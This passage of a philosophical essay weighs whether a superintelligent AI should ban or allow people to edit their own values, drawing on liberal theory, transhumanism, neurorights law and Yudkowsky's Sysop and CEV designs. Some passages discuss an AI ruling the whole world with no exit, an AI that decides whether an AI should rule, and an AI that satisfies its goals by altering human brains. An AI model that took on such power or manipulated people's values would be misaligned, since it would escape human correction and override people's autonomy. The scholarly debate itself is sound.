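The six people who still want wilderness might say that humanity has a character of its own and may preserve it, as the Pueblo preserve theirs. Ben-Porath observes that liberal theorists tend to picture cultural enclaves inside a dominant society. But humanity as a whole has no larger human society pressing it to assimilate, so it could use such a right only against the humans who want to edit themselves. In Kymlicka's terms, this would be an internal restriction.

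The six might reply that heavily edited people no longer belong to humanity and are therefore outsiders. But the ban would apply to the four before the edit, while they are still members. A religious court could have used the same argument to defend punishing converts. If edited people already existed and threatened everyone else, protecting the others would count as an external protection. That would justify limits on what edited people may do to their neighbours, but it wouldn't justify a ban on becoming one of them.

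The superintelligence is the one outsider from which humanity might need protection. That is a good reason to limit the AI's influence over human values, but it gives the AI no authority to limit people's influence over their own.

Even a group with real outsiders may not have a right to survive. Barbara Herman, in an essay in the same volume as Kymlicka's, holds that communities as such have no such right, although she gives great weight to a community's interest in preserving itself once it can take part in moral discussion with others. The six can ask the four to hear them out, but they can't demand that the four stay the same so that "people who love wilderness" remains an accurate description of humanity.

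Communitarians give a different reason for protecting a group's values. Michael Sandel argued that some aims are part of who a person is, so it makes little sense for her to stand back and ask whether they deserve her loyalty. Kymlicka notes that this could support a system like the millets, because trying to talk people out of such aims would be futile or harmful to them. He finds a partial answer in Rawls's example of Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted Christians until he converted on the road to Damascus. The example shows that people who are quite sure of their aims sometimes revise them.

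A communitarian could accept that and still object to clinics that edit values. Saul believed he had learned something, but a man who has a clinic remove his love of wilderness may have learned nothing. Kymlicka's argument only partly supports the man's choice, because it protects people's ability to revise their aims after examining them. It clearly covers a woman who has decided that her envy is ugly, has failed for years to get rid of it and wants a clinic to remove it. Its support is weaker for someone who changes his values on a dare, and it counts against an edit that would destroy a person's ability to examine her aims. But a ban on every value-changing edit would also stop the woman who wants her envy removed.

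### Leaving as the safeguard

Chandran Kukathas is more willing to leave illiberal groups alone, though he doesn't think groups have rights. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), he argued that groups form, split and change, and that their members often want different things, so a group right tends to strengthen whoever is in charge. He based his tolerance on individuals' freedom to associate. People may live together on whatever terms they accept, however illiberal, as long as each is free to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as many islands in a sea of mutual toleration.

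On this view, a village that lets its members leave may ban value editing among them and expel a woman who goes to a clinic in the city for it. The village doesn't have to show that editing is harmful.

Susan Moller Okin objected that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she described communities where girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that a good woman's place is at home. Such a girl may have no money and no idea how she would live elsewhere. She may also love her family and her religion, and Okin thought it unfair to make her give them up to be treated as an equal. In earlier work on marriage, Okin had argued that the spouse who can leave more easily has more say at home. A formal right to leave can therefore strengthen the people who already have the most power.

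Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), distinguished three kinds of loss that a person may suffer by leaving a group. Some losses are part of what leaving means, as when a man who gives up Catholicism can no longer receive its sacraments. Others come from choices that the remaining members are entitled to make, such as no longer inviting him to dinner. The rest are losses that nobody has a right to impose, such as his employer firing him for leaving the church. Barry thought a state should prevent or make up for losses of the third kind, and he considered it excessive that Hutterites who left lost everything.

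Barry's division works well for value editing. If a woman edits away her faith, she will no longer share the comfort her friends find in prayer, and they may drift away from her. An AI should not prevent either loss, but it could stop the village from taking her house and give her enough money to start again.

Kukathas would disagree with some of this. He holds that someone may stay because she would lose a great deal by leaving, yet still be free to go. He also worries about giving a central authority the power to reform every community it finds too hard to leave. He is right that this power is dangerous. But *Hofer* shows that a right to leave can be worth little when it is hard to use. If that right is the only protection a community's members have, a frightened nineteen-year-old with no savings should be able to use it.

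### When one AI governs everywhere

A superintelligence could easily supply much of what Okin and Barry found missing. It could pay for transport, housing and education, and tell every member of every community what life is like elsewhere. But Kukathas wrote in his 1992 article that the most important condition for a real freedom to leave is a wider society that is open to those who do. If the AI forbids value editing and governs the entire world, anyone who leaves one community for another will still be under the ban.

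The same difficulty affects any claim that people accept the AI's rule by staying under it. John Locke thought that a man who had only tacitly consented to a government could leave and join another, or found a new one in some empty place. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no such choice. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Under a worldwide AI, even the richest and best-educated people would be in the peasant's position. Settling on another planet would help only if the AI did not rule there too.

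Leaving also puts pressure on rulers. A village that loses its young people may relax its rules, and a country that loses its doctors may raise their pay. An AI that ruled everywhere would lose nobody, whatever it did. An aligned AI might treat people well anyway, but people would be relying on its values alone, with no way to protect themselves if its makers had intended the wrong thing.

### Many communities under one framework

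One remedy is to divide the world into separate jurisdictions. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick began by imagining that anyone could create a world and fill it with people, all of whom could leave to create worlds of their own. He called a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Members of a stable world can't be exploited, because anyone who could get more elsewhere would leave.

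Nozick proposed a framework in which people could found and try out whatever kinds of community they like, including communist and strictly religious ones, but nobody could force one on anybody else. A central authority would settle disputes between communities, prevent attacks and enforce the right to leave.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014). Groups with incompatible ideals each settle an island and run it as they please. A central government prevents wars, handles cross-border problems such as pollution, and protects islands from unwanted influence. If one island wants to avoid a certain kind of entertainment, for example, its neighbours may not broadcast it there.

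A superintelligence could act as this central government, but the remedy works only if it leaves value editing to the islands. If the shared framework bans editing, nobody can escape the ban by moving to another island. If it doesn't, some islands will ban editing and others will make it widely available. An island's ban is much easier to justify than a worldwide one because residents who object can leave. That same freedom to leave means island bans can't keep humanity's values coherent. The islands' values might well drift further apart than those of the ten people in one territory ever did, since people who liked editing would gather in the same places.

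Suppose that, after four of those ten people have edited away their love of wilderness, the AI splits the territory by headcount. The six get 60% of it, and the four get 40% and build over all of theirs. If the six leave half of their share wild, 30% of the whole territory stays wild, the same as when the AI averaged everyone's preferences. To keep 50% of the whole wild, they must fit their homes and farms into the remaining 10%. Separation gives the six control over their own share, but the four's new values still leave them with less wilderness or less room for homes and farms. Separation would suit them better if they wanted instead to live among people who loved the woods.

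Unmodified communities could also claim protection from modified neighbours. Kymlicka's external protections fit this case quite well because the neighbours are outside the group. An unmodified island could own its land collectively, control who settles there, keep its own schools and refuse advertisements from clinics. It could also veto nearby projects that would make its way of life impossible. Borders would help it less against neighbours who became vastly richer or more numerous.

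These protections let the island keep out salesmen, but not stop its own members from leaving or learning what the salesmen offer. Herman draws a similar distinction between two communities that want to control their children's education. One wants to preserve its language and customs. The other wants to shield its children from any favourable or even neutral account of other values, and she thinks this community's claim carries no moral weight because it teaches intolerance. An island would be like the first community if it taught its children to love their unedited lives, and like the second if it taught them nothing about edited people except to fear them.

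### Who enforces the right to leave?

When a community won't let people leave, somebody stronger than any community has to get them out. The Ottoman rulers had that strength. In 1856 they sided with liberal reformers in the non-Muslim millets and demanded more democratic constitutions, though the patriarchs kept much of their power. The reformers may have welcomed the help, but the episode also shows that the empire could change the terms on which the millets governed themselves.

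An AI strong enough to open every island's harbour could also close them all. Nozick's framework depends on a central authority that keeps to its few tasks, and residents could not escape an AI that went beyond them. The islands could control the AI jointly, as members of a democratic federation would, but then votes would protect the residents, rather than the ability to leave. Limiting the AI to a few tasks at least makes abuse easier to notice, because everyone can see whether the boats are running. An AI that also decided which values cohere would be much harder to check.

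The enforcer also has to make sure that people who leave have somewhere to go. In both schemes, communities may turn newcomers away, so a man whose edits have made him strange might be free to leave his island but find that no other will take him. At least one place would have to admit anybody and be good enough that a reasonable person might choose it over a bad home.

Nozick admitted that children were a harder problem. He thought they must somehow learn what other communities are like, even though their parents might think it important that they didn't. An AI could require every island to let a visitor describe the alternatives, and could offer each young adult a free year somewhere else. Some communities would hate this, and a few might not survive it. The Amish have survived even though, as Justice White observed, many of their children leave for the outside world.

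Douglas's proposal to ask the children would have limits even if the AI could interview each child in private. A fourteen-year-old who has known only one way of life will probably say that she likes it. Her answer would count for more after the year away, but it would still count for very little if her parents had edited her to prefer home.

### Someone edited to want to stay

A community that could edit its members' values could keep them without physically preventing them from leaving. Suppose an island edits its residents so that they never want to leave. They have money, an education, a standing offer of a place elsewhere and a daily boat, but nobody goes. By Nozick's definition the island is perfectly stable, because no one there can imagine a world they would rather live in. He meant stability to show that a community treats its members well enough to keep them, but the island's stability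 shows only that the edit worked.

The right to leave protects people only if bad treatment can make them want to use it. A low rate of departure isn't suspicious in itself, since people who are happy at home also stay. A better test is whether residents would leave if they were mistreated. A woman who loves her island would still leave if its leaders began beating her, so she can use her right even if she never does. An edit to her values that would keep her there through the beatings takes that ability away.

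It also matters whether she consented to the edit. If she didn't, the island confined her as much as if it had locked the harbour, and the AI should offer to reverse the edit. Her refusal can't settle the matter, because the edit may have caused it. The AI might temporarily restore her old values and let her choose then. That would be a serious intrusion on the person she is now, though easier to justify than leaving her as her captors made her. Editing a child this way would close off her future more completely than any school policy could, and she would have no earlier adult values to restore.

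The guru's follower is a harder case because she chose her edit as an adult. Nozick would probably allow the edit, since he thought a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Kukathas's position seems to allow it too, as long as she was free to refuse. But he argues for tolerating illiberal groups because their members can leave, and that reason no longer applies to her once she is edited.

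The AI could change how it treats the guru instead of forbidding the edit. A group whose members can still leave could keep its affairs private, but a group that accepts members who can't leave would have to admit inspectors. They would remove any member the group abused, whatever that member said at the time. The woman could still have her edit, and the guru would know that someone was watching how he treated her. This protects her body and property better than her mind, because inspectors can recognise an injury more easily than they can tell whether she is devoted or captive.

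## Morphological freedom and its critics, 1990 to 2026

Transhumanists discuss self-modification directly, unlike Mill, Feinberg and Kukathas. They think people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and some treat this freedom as a basic right.

The philosopher Max More named the modern transhumanist movement in a 1990 essay, by his account in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. In his view, human nature has no "claim on our allegiance", because it is only one stage of evolution and people can learn to reshape it. He meant character as well as bodies, and *The Extropian Principles* (1992), a manifesto for his Extropy Institute, listed moral self-improvement alongside the intellectual and physical kinds. He later imagined posthumans with more joy, less anger, or any other emotional changes they each preferred.

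In the 1996 version of the manifesto, More rejected coercion both as paternalistic protection and for the supposed "good of the whole". That rules out stopping the four people in the territory, whether for their own sake or to keep humanity's values coherent. He argued that compulsion weakens the link between what people choose and what happens to them, and thought that no group of experts could gather the knowledge scattered across a society. A superintelligence could gather far more of it, but some of that knowledge won't exist until people try new ways of living.

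In a September 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, More settled on "self-ownership" as the name for the underlying principle, but two years later he was thinking of changing it to "personal autonomy". The choice matters for the guru's follower because an owner may normally destroy what she owns. Self-ownership would therefore let the follower destroy her own ability to choose, while a right that exists to protect autonomy probably wouldn't.

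Transhumanists also disagree about rule by a superintelligence. According to More, some on the left of the movement favour a world government, which a superintelligent machine might control. Libertarians who expect such a machine tend to picture it as a guide or a local governor.

### Sandberg's derivation

Max More used "morphological freedom" to mean the ability to alter one's body through technology. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued in *Morphological Freedom* (2001) that it is a moral right, and tried to derive it from rights most people already accept.

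He begins with a right to life, meaning that nobody may stop another person from surviving. He adds a right to seek happiness, since the freedom to live has little point without a chance of happiness. These two rights imply a right to freedom, because people must act to survive, find happiness in different things, and disagree about how to reach even shared goals. Freedom in turn requires a right to one's own body, because anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey. He concludes from these rights that if someone's pursuit of happiness requires a bodily change, whether dyeing their hair or changing their sex, they have a right to make it.

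The last step is the weakest. The right to one's body explains why nobody may operate on a woman against her will, but an AI that closed every clinic wouldn't touch anybody's body. Her claim to the operation therefore depends mostly on the right to freedom, and nearly everyone accepts some limits on that. Sandberg wrote in 2001 that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule morphological freedom, but in a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, he accepts that other moral duties limit it.

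Sandberg describes morphological freedom as a negative right, meaning that nobody may stop a man who wants green skin, but nobody has to help him. Gregor Wolbring objects that this leaves disabled people with only other people's altruism to protect them. Dale Carrico argues that real consent to modification requires trustworthy information and perhaps a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Sandberg sees this as the usual dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources. A superintelligence could probably supply enough resources to satisfy both sides.

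The same right protects people who don't want to change. Sandberg imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing every disabled person. Many would be delighted, but others have built their lives and self-image around their disability and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack. He thinks the right to change and the right to refuse support each other. As new treatments become familiar, he expects people to stop fearing them and lose interest in rules against forced treatment, but to keep defending the principle behind those rules if it also protects treatments they want.

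An AI that banned value editing to keep humanity's values coherent would separate the two halves of Sandberg's right, the freedom to modify oneself and the freedom not to be modified. It would leave people's values alone only as long as they stayed close to everybody else's. If coherence justifies stopping someone from leaving the majority, it's hard to see why it wouldn't also justify editing a lifelong dissenter into agreement, which would make humanity's values more coherent than any ban could. Refusing someone an operation is morally different from forcing one on her, but to explain the difference, the AI would have to appeal to something like Sandberg's right.

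Sandberg also argues that centralized power spreads mistakes. One person's bad decision about her own body mostly affects her, whereas a government's bad decision affects everybody and leaves them little recourse. This argument is even stronger for an AI that governs the whole world. But if the AI freezes the target, a bad edit mostly affects the person who made it, whereas following would spread the harm to everyone else in the territory. So anyone who accepts Sandberg's argument has a reason to prefer freezing to following.

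### From the body to a person's values

Sandberg extends morphological freedom to the brain. He argues that people think with their bodies, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and a ban on changing the brain would prevent people from reaching some mental states. But he limits the 2001 paper to informed, consenting adults, and sets aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain" as a special case, like mental illness. He is right that a principle can survive some hard cases at its edges, but deliberate value editing is one of the cases he set aside.

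His derivation works well for some of these edits. A woman who hates her own envy already thinks she would be happier without it, so removing it serves her pursuit of happiness just as changing her hair colour might. It works less well for a man who loves the woods and wants to stop loving them. The edit changes what will make him happy, and it isn't clear whether the right to pursue happiness protects the happiness he seeks now or the happiness he would seek afterward. But people don't have to prove that a tattoo will serve their happiness before they get one, and if the right to freedom covers pointless tattoos, it may cover pointless edits too.

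In his later chapter, Sandberg considers three foundations for the right, which he takes from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, and each sets a different limit. If the right protects autonomy, it doesn't cover changes that undermine autonomy. If it protects people's interests, it excludes most permanent reductions in intelligence. If it comes from a human nature whose core is the capacity for self-change, people may remove anything except that capacity. The guru's follower wants to give up her autonomy and most of her capacity for self-change, so her edit would probably fall outside the right. The four who lose interest in wilderness keep their autonomy, their capacity for self-change and their intelligence.

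### Authorship, equality and mastery

The conservative journal The New Atlantis described morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". A liberal could gladly accept that description, but the more serious critics argue that self-modification would damage something liberals need.

Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that genetic enhancement could undermine a person's sense of authorship over her own life. Suppose parents choose genes that make their daughter musical. If they had only pushed her to practise, she could argue with them, and as an adult she could reinterpret or reject what they wanted, but she can't argue with a genetic design that was complete before she was born. Habermas thinks this would give parents a kind of authority over their children that free and equal people don't have over one another, and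 that the daughter might come to see her own wishes as partly someone else's work.

Habermas's argument is close to the open future argument, and both concern choices that parents make for children. In *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, Charo observes that debates about altering our own fate often turn into debates about altering our children's. An adult who edits herself is still the author of the change. If the AI stops her, she keeps the values that nature and her upbringing gave her, but she keeps them because the AI decided she should. Habermas's argument therefore counts against the AI at least as much as against her.

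In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights despite their very different talents because they share a human nature, a complicated mixture of reason, emotion and moral sense. He thought these traits were so entangled that nobody could safely remove the bad ones. For example, jealousy is tied to love, and aggression to the ability to defend oneself. He worried that if some people redesigned this mixture, either they or the people who hadn't might stop recognizing the other group as equals.

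More replies that moral status should depend on traits such as sentience and the ability to reason, not on species. That is a good answer about how people ought to treat one another, but Fukuyama was also predicting how they would. His prediction is most plausible for people who remove their own sympathy or sense of fairness. It gives little reason to stop someone from removing her love of wilderness, which many unedited people never had. It is also a problem for anyone who wants a superintelligence to enforce the ban, because if respect for equal rights depends on a shared human nature, people should be very nervous about a ruler without that nature.

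In "The Case against Perfection" (2004) and a later book, Michael Sandel objects to enhancement even when it is safe and fair. He thinks the drive to master human nature makes people less able to appreciate what they didn't choose. Parents learn humility from having children they can't design. Talented people who see their gifts as luck have a reason to share with those who were less lucky, and they would lose that reason if everyone chose their own traits. In the book he adds that people who change themselves to fit the world may stop trying to improve the world. If workers can edit themselves to enjoy monotonous jobs, employers will have less reason to make the jobs better.

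That last point is a real drawback of value editing, even for people who don't revere nature. But a superintelligence that decided which values humanity could develop would exercise more mastery over human nature than any clinic. Sandel's argument might persuade people not to edit themselves, but it would be an odd reason to give an AI control over that choice.

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond current human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and later work, he argues that many experiences are valuable to people because they are human, and that a radically enhanced person might find her marriage or her life's work trivial. She would be glad afterward to have changed, but Agar thinks this need not persuade her to change now. He compares her to the people in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, whose replacements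 are content. He also fears that radically enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, which could justify sacrificing ordinary people when their interests conflict.

The argument about marriage and work gives people a reason to refuse radical enhancement. It doesn't justify others refusing it for them, since some people care less than Agar does about the human goods they would lose. But the argument about moral status concerns harm to others, so it would support restricting a few extreme enhancements even if the people who wanted them had thought carefully about their choice.

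### A treaty to protect the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty to ban cloning and inheritable genetic alteration. Countries that joined would have outlawed starting a pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo. The three feared that posthumans might see ordinary people as inferior and enslave or kill them, or that ordinary people might attack first. They also argued that no scientist, company or single country had the right to alter the species, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could authorize it.

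The proposal, which never became law, is an early version of the restriction discussed here, with governments in place of an AI. It does fairly well on both tests. It isn't paternalistic toward adults, because it aims to prevent a war and doesn't stop anyone from modifying herself. It has some legitimacy because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and they can usually leave, whereas no country could stay out or leave if an AI governed everywhere.

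The reasoning could extend from embryos to adults. An adult who has a clinic remove her concern for ordinary people would be dangerous at once, whereas a modified embryo would take decades to grow up. But this only supports restricting edits that remove concern for others, and few value edits do that. The reasoning also assumes that nobody is strong enough to keep the peace between humans and posthumans. A superintelligence might be strong enough, and it would then have less reason than the governments of 2002 to prevent posthumans from existing.

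### The reversal test, applied to empathy

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from a bias in favour of whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (2006) cites a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the one the other group had.

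Bostrom and Ord propose checking for this bias by asking someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she believes that the present level is better than any nearby level. That can be true of very few levels, so she should explain why it is true of this one. If she can't, she may prefer the present level only because she is used to it.

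Suppose a safe treatment would raise everyone's empathy by a tenth. An opponent predicts that people would be exhausted by each other's distress. If she also opposes lowering empathy by a tenth, because people would be crueller, she needs to explain why the present amount is right.

Evolution favours traits that spread genes, and human empathy developed in small groups, long before anyone's decisions could affect strangers on other continents. This weakens the argument a critic might make that evolution has already found the best level of empathy. The critic might also say that surgeons and judges would struggle to adjust to a higher level, which is probably true but might be temporary. If she objects that the results are too uncertain, that uncertainty includes good surprises as well as bad ones, such as a more empathetic population starting fewer wars.

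Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test accounts for all such drawbacks at once. Suppose a chemical in the water supply starts dulling people's empathy, and everyone takes a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical disappears, and empathy begins to rise above its old level. Should the government put the chemical back? Anyone who says no has some reason to think raising empathy would have been good in the first place.

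An opponent of an increase can also pass the test by welcoming a decrease. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor moral guide because it favours people who are close by or appealing, so someone who agreed with him might prefer less of it. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass in a similar way, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

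Perhaps few people would want the treatment anyway. Sandberg cites a 2008 survey in which 35% to 54% of students were willing to enhance traits such as rote memory, reflexes and mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. They were less willing to change traits they considered central to who they were. Voluntary editing might therefore change people's values more slowly than their abilities. But students' answers to a hypothetical question are only weak evidence of what people would choose once their friends and colleagues had already had the treatment.

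The test is less reliable for empathy than for memory because empathy affects how people judge the results. Bostrom and Ord assume that there is a fixed fact about how good each level would be. But if everyone's ideal is the level of empathy they already have, people at any level can refuse either an increase or a decrease without being biased toward the status quo.

The opposite problem arises if people always want slightly more empathy than they have. Suppose a woman at level 5 considers 6 ideal and scores each level as minus its squared distance from 6. Her present level scores −1, level 6 scores 0 and level 8 scores −4. She has the treatment and reaches 6, but her ideal is now 7, and when she reaches 7 it becomes 8. She approves of every step and ends up at 8, which by her original standard is worse than staying at 5.

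Greater intelligence also changes how people judge, but a more intelligent person can often point to mistakes that her earlier self would have recognized as mistakes. A more empathetic person may have no such evidence that her judgment has improved. She gives other people's suffering more weight than she used to, but people disagree about whether the new weight is more accurate.

Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak. The test also covers only consequences, so it can't settle whether people have a right to edit themselves or to stop others from doing so. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than its inventors think, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues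 that a bias toward valuable things that already exist can be rational. This would help explain why a woman might keep her love of the countryside even if a clinic offered her an equally good attachment to the sea. Nebel's argument gives an AI less reason to make her keep that love if she no longer values it.

The test is also useful against a ban on value editing. Anyone who thinks faster change in human values would be bad should say whether slower change would be good. Hardly anyone wants an AI to suppress novels and political arguments to slow that change. But the present pace results from mass schooling, cheap travel and the internet, so it is unlikely to be the best one. A defender of the ban could reply that the problem is the method rather than the speed, because a novel gives people reasons to change their values, while a clinic could change them without giving any. That is a better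 argument, but it applies only to people who edit their values without a reason.

### What the law protects

In August 2001, a member of the Extropians' mailing list asked whether any laws threatened morphological freedom, and Sandberg answered that governments already regulated self-modification heavily. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 was stricter towards adults than the treaty Annas and his colleagues would propose in 2002. In countries that have ratified the convention, doctors may alter a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. A healthy adult there can't have her genes edited to make her more patient, even if she fully understands the risks. The rule doesn't cover drugs or implants.

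More recent legal work concerns devices that read or alter brain activity. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last three protect people from having others read their brain data, harm their minds or change their personalities without consent. Some advocates of cognitive liberty define it to include a right to alter one's own mind. Ienca and Andorno recognized this broader definition but concentrated on the right to refuse.

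Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, legislation must set the conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment protects people from imposed change but doesn't give them a right to change themselves, and legislators could cite it to justify restricting voluntary self-modification.

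In the first major case under the amendment, Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, sued the American company Emotiv over how it stored his data from a headset he had bought, which records electrical activity in the brain. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Because the headset couldn't change a user's values, the court didn't need to decide whether Chileans may modify their own values.

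UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It stresses informed consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns that employers might use the devices to monitor staff. These provisions mostly protect people from others. The recommendation isn't binding, so it gives nobody an enforceable right to refuse an edit or to have one. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Connecticut did the same, effective July 2026. Those laws govern what companies do with the data and don't cover self-modification.

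Someone defending a value-changing edit in court might do better to cite Article 18 of the much older Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), under which freedom of thought includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. The drafters had religious converts in mind, though, and a judge could reasonably hold that the right to adopt a new belief doesn't include a right to have a clinic install it.

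## The first designs for a benevolent superintelligence, 2001 to 2012

Governments have to enforce laws like these without being able to examine people's minds. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, began publishing designs for an AI that could examine them. Over the next seven years he became less sure that a kind AI would let people modify their own minds however they liked.

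### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a possible future called the Sysop Scenario, after the old term for a system operator. A superintelligent AI controls all the matter in the solar system, much as an operating system controls a computer. Everyone gets an equal share, about a six-billionth each in 2001, and the AI does whatever people ask with their own shares. But it refuses requests to kill anyone, give one person more than an equal share, or upgrade someone's mind against their will.

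Someone who hated interference would hardly notice the Sysop. They could do anything with their own matter, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, they would get something like a computer's "illegal operation" error.

These limits protect people from each other but let them change their own minds as they choose. The AI would make people superintelligent if they asked. It would also let the four who want to stop caring about wilderness make their edit, and the guru's follower make hers. The rule against involuntary alteration would then make the follower's edit permanent, because the AI couldn't reverse it unless she asked, and she never would.

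Yudkowsky wanted a single system over everyone because he doubted that separate ones could last. He considered the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people are minds running on computers in self-governing communities, and supposed that each community had its own superintelligence. If attack were easier than defence, he argued, somebody would eventually build an aggressive AI that would absorb everyone who wasn't already protected. If defence were easier, a ruler could torture trillions of people and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Under a Sysop, communities could still run by their own rules, but nobody could create a person in order to torment them.

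Nozick's framework needed a central authority for similar reasons, but he didn't have to deal with people who could copy themselves. If the AI redivided the solar system whenever a new person appeared, someone who edited herself to want a million copies would soon control far more than her share. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who creates a person should have to give that person enough matter to support them. This rule would stop edited people from crowding out everyone else without restricting how they edit their minds.

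The consent rule also restrains the AI. Yudkowsky noticed that an AI built to adopt whatever goals satisfied people most could satisfy them by altering their brains. Restriction gets its perfect score in the territory of ten in a similar but milder way.

The Sysop isn't paternalistic, but its claim to legitimacy is weak because people don't elect it and can't leave. Yudkowsky thought programmers shouldn't decide whether a Sysop should exist, so he left that to the first superintelligent AI, which means an AI would decide whether an AI should rule. If no single entity could safely hold so much power, that first AI ought to favour many independent civilizations.

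### What Fred would want

The Sysop does what people ask, and people often ask for the wrong thing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Under CEV, the AI acts on humanity's volitions, which it extrapolates by predicting what people would want if they were different in four ways.

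They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, or better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought. They would be more the people they wished they were. Fred claims he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he ever wanted to. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", because people form their values among other people and an AI shouldn't extrapolate someone as if she had spent her life alone in a padded cell.

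The change to Fred's hatred is an imagined self-modification that alters his values, and the AI treats the result as better evidence of what Fred wants than his present wishes are. So under CEV, not every value edit can count as a corruption of the person. Yudkowsky adds that if self-modification were routine, people would probably see Fred's regret after editing himself as much the same as his regret on learning where the diamond was.

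But he didn't think all such changes were improvements. Arbital explains that an AI shouldn't just predict what civilization will believe in a thousand years and act on that, because by then everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. An AI following CEV would tell good changes from bad ones based partly on what sort of person each individual wishes to be.

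Yudkowsky gives three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree, at medium distance she would need a long education first, and at long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

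### Trying out a ban

Suppose an AI running CEV considers banning edits that make a person permanently obedient to someone else. It extrapolates what everyone would want and finds that most people would want the ban. Some of their answers have a lot of spread because they depend on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether a man loses his daughter to a guru or finds peace in a strict religious order. Others are muddled. One woman wants the ban while the edit is legal, because she fears being tempted, but she would resent the ban as soon as it stopped her. The answers also vary in distance, since some people would support the ban once they heard that the edit was permanent, and others only after years of studying psychology.

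The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among volitions that have little spread or muddle, unopposed by strong disagreement. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. In the territory, six people who would mildly prefer that nobody edited their values might not outweigh one woman who has longed for years to be rid of her envy.

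The AI should also need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep humanity out of one. A ban on obedience edits rules out only a few futures, so it needs relatively little agreement. A ban on every value-changing edit would need far more, because it would confine humanity to the narrow range of futures in which its values stay close to what they are now. An AI that tried to keep humanity's values coherent would also be steering humanity into a narrow range of futures, which this rule makes difficult.

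The rule still favours prevention, which is easier to accept when the danger is an asteroid than when it is a change a woman wants to make to her own mind. She could fairly object that she is the one saying no, because she is refusing the ban. Yudkowsky's own example shows how far this preference for prevention might go. In it, people's unimaginably distant future selves will probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today can understand. He thinks that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it. If the future selves valued a love of wilderness instead, the AI could stop the four from removing their own love of wilderness and be unable to tell them why.

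Yudkowsky thinks a person who wants to help Fred shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where he would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky holds a superintelligence to a different standard. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him, then granted the wish when Fred angrily told it to follow orders, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting him. If Fred understood the warning, refusing him would be hard paternalism.

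None of this gives the AI a reason to make people agree. The coherence in CEV is agreement that the AI finds among people's volitions. If those volitions diverge everywhere, the right answer is that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and Yudkowsky says the AI must not force a different answer. An AI that blocked self-modification to keep people's volitions in agreement would be tampering with the evidence it was meant to consult.

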